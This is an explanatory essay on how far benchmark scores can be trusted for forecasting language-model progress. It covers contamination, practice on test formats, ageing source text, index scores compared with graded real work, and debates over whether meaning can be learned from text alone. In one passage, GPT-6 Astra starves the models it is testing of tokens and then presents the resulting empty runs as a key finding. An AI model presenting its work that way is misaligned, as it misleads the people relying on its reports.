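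Researchers can estimate how much contamination affects scores by writing a new test that matches the old one. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* for GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. So contamination had inflated some scores, but even the affected models had learned to solve problems they had never seen.

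Models can score lower on a rewritten test for reasons other than contamination. *WinoWhat* found that models did worse on its rephrased WinoGrande sentences, but a search of training data for the originals suggested that memorisation explained very little of the drop. The models may instead have been sensitive to wording, which is also a failure of comprehension.

Evidence on the newest models is thin, and the best example comes from a video game rather than a reading test. Mantell and Stewart describe an Epoch AI benchmark based on *Slay the Spire*, a strategy game that is nearly a decade old and much discussed online. At the hardest setting, GPT-6 Astra won 17% of its runs in the original and 35% in a sequel released in 2026. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, and top players win an estimated 95% of runs there, compared with 85% in the original. The odds of winning were about 3.4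 times higher in the sequel for top players and 2.6 times higher for Astra. Familiarity with the original may have helped Astra a little, but it can't account for most of its skill.

### Practising the format

Developers can also train a model on questions like those in a test, without using any of the test's own items. This isn't cheating and may be useful in itself, but it makes scores hard to compare over time.

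*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) found that, among open base models with the same training compute, those trained after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU than older ones. When the researchers then trained every model further on the same multiple-choice questions, the newer models' advantage essentially disappeared.

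They also changed the format of two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag. In the usual format, which compares the probabilities a model gives to different continuations, newer models had no clear advantage. When the same items appeared as lettered options in the style of MMLU, the newer models did much better. The items required the same knowledge in both formats, so the newer models' advantage came mostly from skill at answering lettered questions.

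A forecaster who had attributed those 7 points to better training methods and extended the trend would have been forecasting progress in taking tests. Such practice stops producing further gains once every developer provides it. It may also partly explain why more recent models score lower on IFBench than on IFEval.

### When the test's text gets old

Even a clean test can become a less reliable measure as its text ages. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) grouped test items by the year of the underlying text and scored the same models on each group. Because the models were the same, any trend across years had to come from the text or the task.

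Scores changed with the age of the source texts, but the direction depended on the task. Two versions of GPT-5.6 did better on questions about more recent news articles, in a set from 2007 to 2020. The same two models did worse on newer scientific papers, in a set from 2012 to 2025, when predicting which work a paper cites. There is therefore no standard correction for a benchmark's age, such as subtracting a point a year.

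Thomas and colleagues then asked which past results best predict a model's score on the next year's text. They used 19 open models and 12 datasets, most of them from science, medicine, law and computer security. The latest year's scores were the best single-year predictor. Prediction errors grew steadily as the results got older, up to a gap of eight years, and the frequency of large errors rose fastest.

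Suppose a model scores 80%, 78%, 76%, 74% and 72% on text from five successive years. The usual benchmark score pools all five years and gives 76%. If the model scores 70% on the next year's text, the pooled score is off by 6 points and the latest year's score by 2. Across the study, using the latest year instead of the pooled average cut the average error by about a third. With monthly results, using the latest month cut it by about a fifth, and forecasting methods that model the whole series did better still.

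Web text also changes over time. When Thomas and colleagues trained small models on web text from single years, each model predicted text from nearby years best, and models trained on older text did worse on newer text than models trained on newer text did on older text. Some of this change comes from how the text was gathered. For example, Common Crawl, the main public archive of web pages, expanded its coverage in 2017. But the text changed in other years too.

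SuperGLUE appeared in 2019, so its text is at least seven years old, well within the range where Thomas and colleagues found larger errors. A rising SuperGLUE score would show that models read the text of the 2010s better, but not how well they read this year's contracts. It is unclear how much this matters for ordinary reading, because most of Thomas and colleagues' 12 datasets also test specialist knowledge, such as how to classify a patent. New topics could lower those scores even if the models read just as well.

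Old benchmarks may still rank models well. In the monthly data, much of the error affected all models alike, so using the latest month improved predictions of scores without improving the choice of model. Over years, however, rankings also became less accurate. Methods that took dates into account roughly halved how often the chosen model was more than two points worse than the best one.

### Equal index scores, unequal work

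A test can use fresh text and an unfamiliar format and still not measure what people need. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) compared six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do. People graded the work against the standard Epoch expects of employees, and none of the models met it. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of Epoch's capability index, but Fable's grades averaged 82% and Astra's 65%.

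The previous month's results had shown the opposite pattern. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65% on the graded work (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*), although Astra was three points ahead on the index. If the two rounds are comparable, OpenAI's next version gained about five index points without improving at Epoch's tasks, while Anthropic's gained eight and improved a lot at those tasks.

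The October round had only 11 tasks, and each model attempted each one once, with no human help. If the difference between two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 30 points, the average difference over 11 tasks has a standard error of about 9 points. A 17-point gap would be just under two standard errors, which is suggestive but could still be partly luck.

The graded tasks include designing graphics, writing short research reports, building interactive data tools and planning experiments. All of them require a model to read instructions and background documents, but it can fail for many reasons other than misreading them. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so few tokens that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. That was poor scientific judgement, and nothing suggests that Astra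 had misread its instructions.

Another failure has more to do with context-sensitivity. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphics and still produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer made a simple one. The model failed to infer an unstated standard from examples, much as a reader might miss an implicature. Hong and colleagues found that models generally did worse when they had to infer a pattern or use judgement, and better on clearly defined work such as coding. The average doesn't separate these failures, and no task tests negation or scope directly. The 17-point gap therefore shows that models with equal index scores can differ greatly in useful work, but not that Fable understands language better than Astra.

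*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) puts the two models in the opposite order, ranking GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 professional tasks from fields such as law, finance and chip design. The evidence also conflicts on how well Astra understands what users want. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds it very poor at working out what a user meant, and says that most feedback from users has been negative. But the same review quotes GDPx's makers, who found that Astra scored 37.6% on their alignment tasks, against 9.3% for Fable 5.2, largely because it asked for permission before acting on healthcare and insurance matters. Knowing when to ask permission may be a different skill from understanding an offhand request.

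### Can a model learn meaning from text alone?

All these objections concern particular tests, and a better test could answer them. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, make an argument that no score on a language model's output could answer. It runs roughly as follows:

1. The meaning of an expression is its connection to what a speaker wants to communicate, which is usually about something outside language.
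2. Understanding an expression means recovering what the speaker wanted to communicate.
3. A language model learns from form alone, which means strings of characters without the intentions or things behind them.
4. Nobody can learn how two things are connected from data that contain only one of them.
5. A model trained only on form therefore can't learn meaning, however much text it gets.

Bender and Koller imagine a clever octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people stranded on separate islands. It learns the statistical patterns of their messages well enough to impersonate one of them in small talk. Then a bear attacks the other person, who asks how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus has never encountered a bear or a stick, and Bender and Koller argue that it couldn't give useful help.

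Some critics reject the first premise. *Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) argues that much of a word's meaning lies in how its concept relates to other concepts. People can understand "postulate" or "unicorn" without having seen one. Text contains much information about such relations, so on this view a model could learn much of what words mean.

The fourth premise is also open to doubt, because text contains many clues about the world. For example, people mostly write that the trophy doesn't fit when it doesn't fit. *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) proves that in some simple formal languages, a learner can work out which expressions mean the same thing from true statements alone. But when an expression's value depends on its context, this can be impossible for any program.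 If the same were true of English, context-sensitivity would be harder to learn from text than precision. However, the proof concerns the worst case in idealised languages, and English text contains many more clues.

The third premise is now the weakest, because many current models also learn from images, from running code and from people's ratings of their answers. Bender and Koller accepted that a model could learn some meaning if its data tied words to something else. Their argument is strongest against models that have only been pretrained on text, which few people now use.

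Bender and Koller also tried the bear question on GPT-2, which gave useless replies. Today's models answer it easily. This shows that their octopus argument gives little help in predicting which questions a model will get right. It doesn't refute the argument, since the internet has plenty of advice about bears and the octopus had none.

Bender and Koller's argument therefore doesn't affect a forecast that some model will reach 90% on a test of lease reading, or a forecast that law firms will stop checking its work. It does matter for a forecast that "models will understand language by 2030", because people who accept the first two premises and people who don't could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the forecast came true. It could also matter for forecasts about cases that resemble nothing in the training data. Someone who finds the argument persuasive should expect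 lower scores on such cases, which a test can check.

### The opposite mistake

Scepticism about scores can go too far. Bowman (2022), who helped create GLUE and SuperGLUE, warns in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* that researchers trying to counter hype often cite the failures of old or weak models as if they applied to current ones. In a well-known 2017 study, adding a misleading sentence to each passage fooled reading systems. Researchers kept citing the study as evidence about the whole field after newer systems had become much harder to fool this way.

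Bowman is concerned that people who underestimate language models will be late in preparing for the harm that strong ones could do. Researchers who understate what models can do also lose credibility when the public can see otherwise.

The HANS finding that language models rely on word overlap is about systems from 2019, so it is easy to misuse as evidence about newer ones. Scores on fresh mathematics problems are a better guide to how much to discount a result. Some models lost 8 points on them, which justifies subtracting a few points from a suspicious score but not dismissing it. Most forecasts of language progress have already been too low, and a forecaster who discounts every gain as test-taking skill risks underestimating progress even more.

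### A better thing to forecast

Specifying new questions every year could make the forecast about lease reading more meaningful. Each January, lawyers would write questions about leases signed in the previous twelve months and keep them private until every model had been tested. The lawyers would include pairs of questions in which changing one word reverses the answer, so that shortcuts fail, and would vary how the model has to respond.

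New questions create a difficulty of their own, because one year's leases may be harder than another's. Running last year's best model on this year's questions solves most of it. If $s(m,t)$ is the score of model $m$ on questions from year $t$, then

$$s(\text{new},2027)-s(\text{old},2026) = \big[s(\text{new},2027)-s(\text{old},2027)\big] + \big[s(\text{old},2027)-s(\text{old},2026)\big]$$

When a benchmark's questions change each year, the change in its published score combines the improvement in the models with the change in the questions. Testing the old model on the new questions separates the two. Suppose the old model scores 84% on the 2026 questions and 81% on the 2027 ones, and the new model scores 88% on the 2027 ones. The published score would rise by only 4 points, because the models improved by 7 points but the new questions lowered scores by 3. With a few years of such results,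 a forecaster could extrapolate the two parts separately.

Forecasts can also cover what happens when people use a model, such as the share of its lease reviews that a lawyer accepts without changes. In one result of this kind, Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task from its evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and the staff now partly automate that step. Removing tasks that models have mastered lowers the average score, so anyone tracking progress this way should keep counting the removed tasks.

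Hong and colleagues also recall that Anson Ho, an Epoch researcher, had earlier tried to hand over his own work to AI. The models failed every task, and Ho forecast that this would no longer be true by the end of the decade. His forecast has a date and concerns an outcome people care about, but scoring it properly would also require a probability and someone other than Ho to judge the work.
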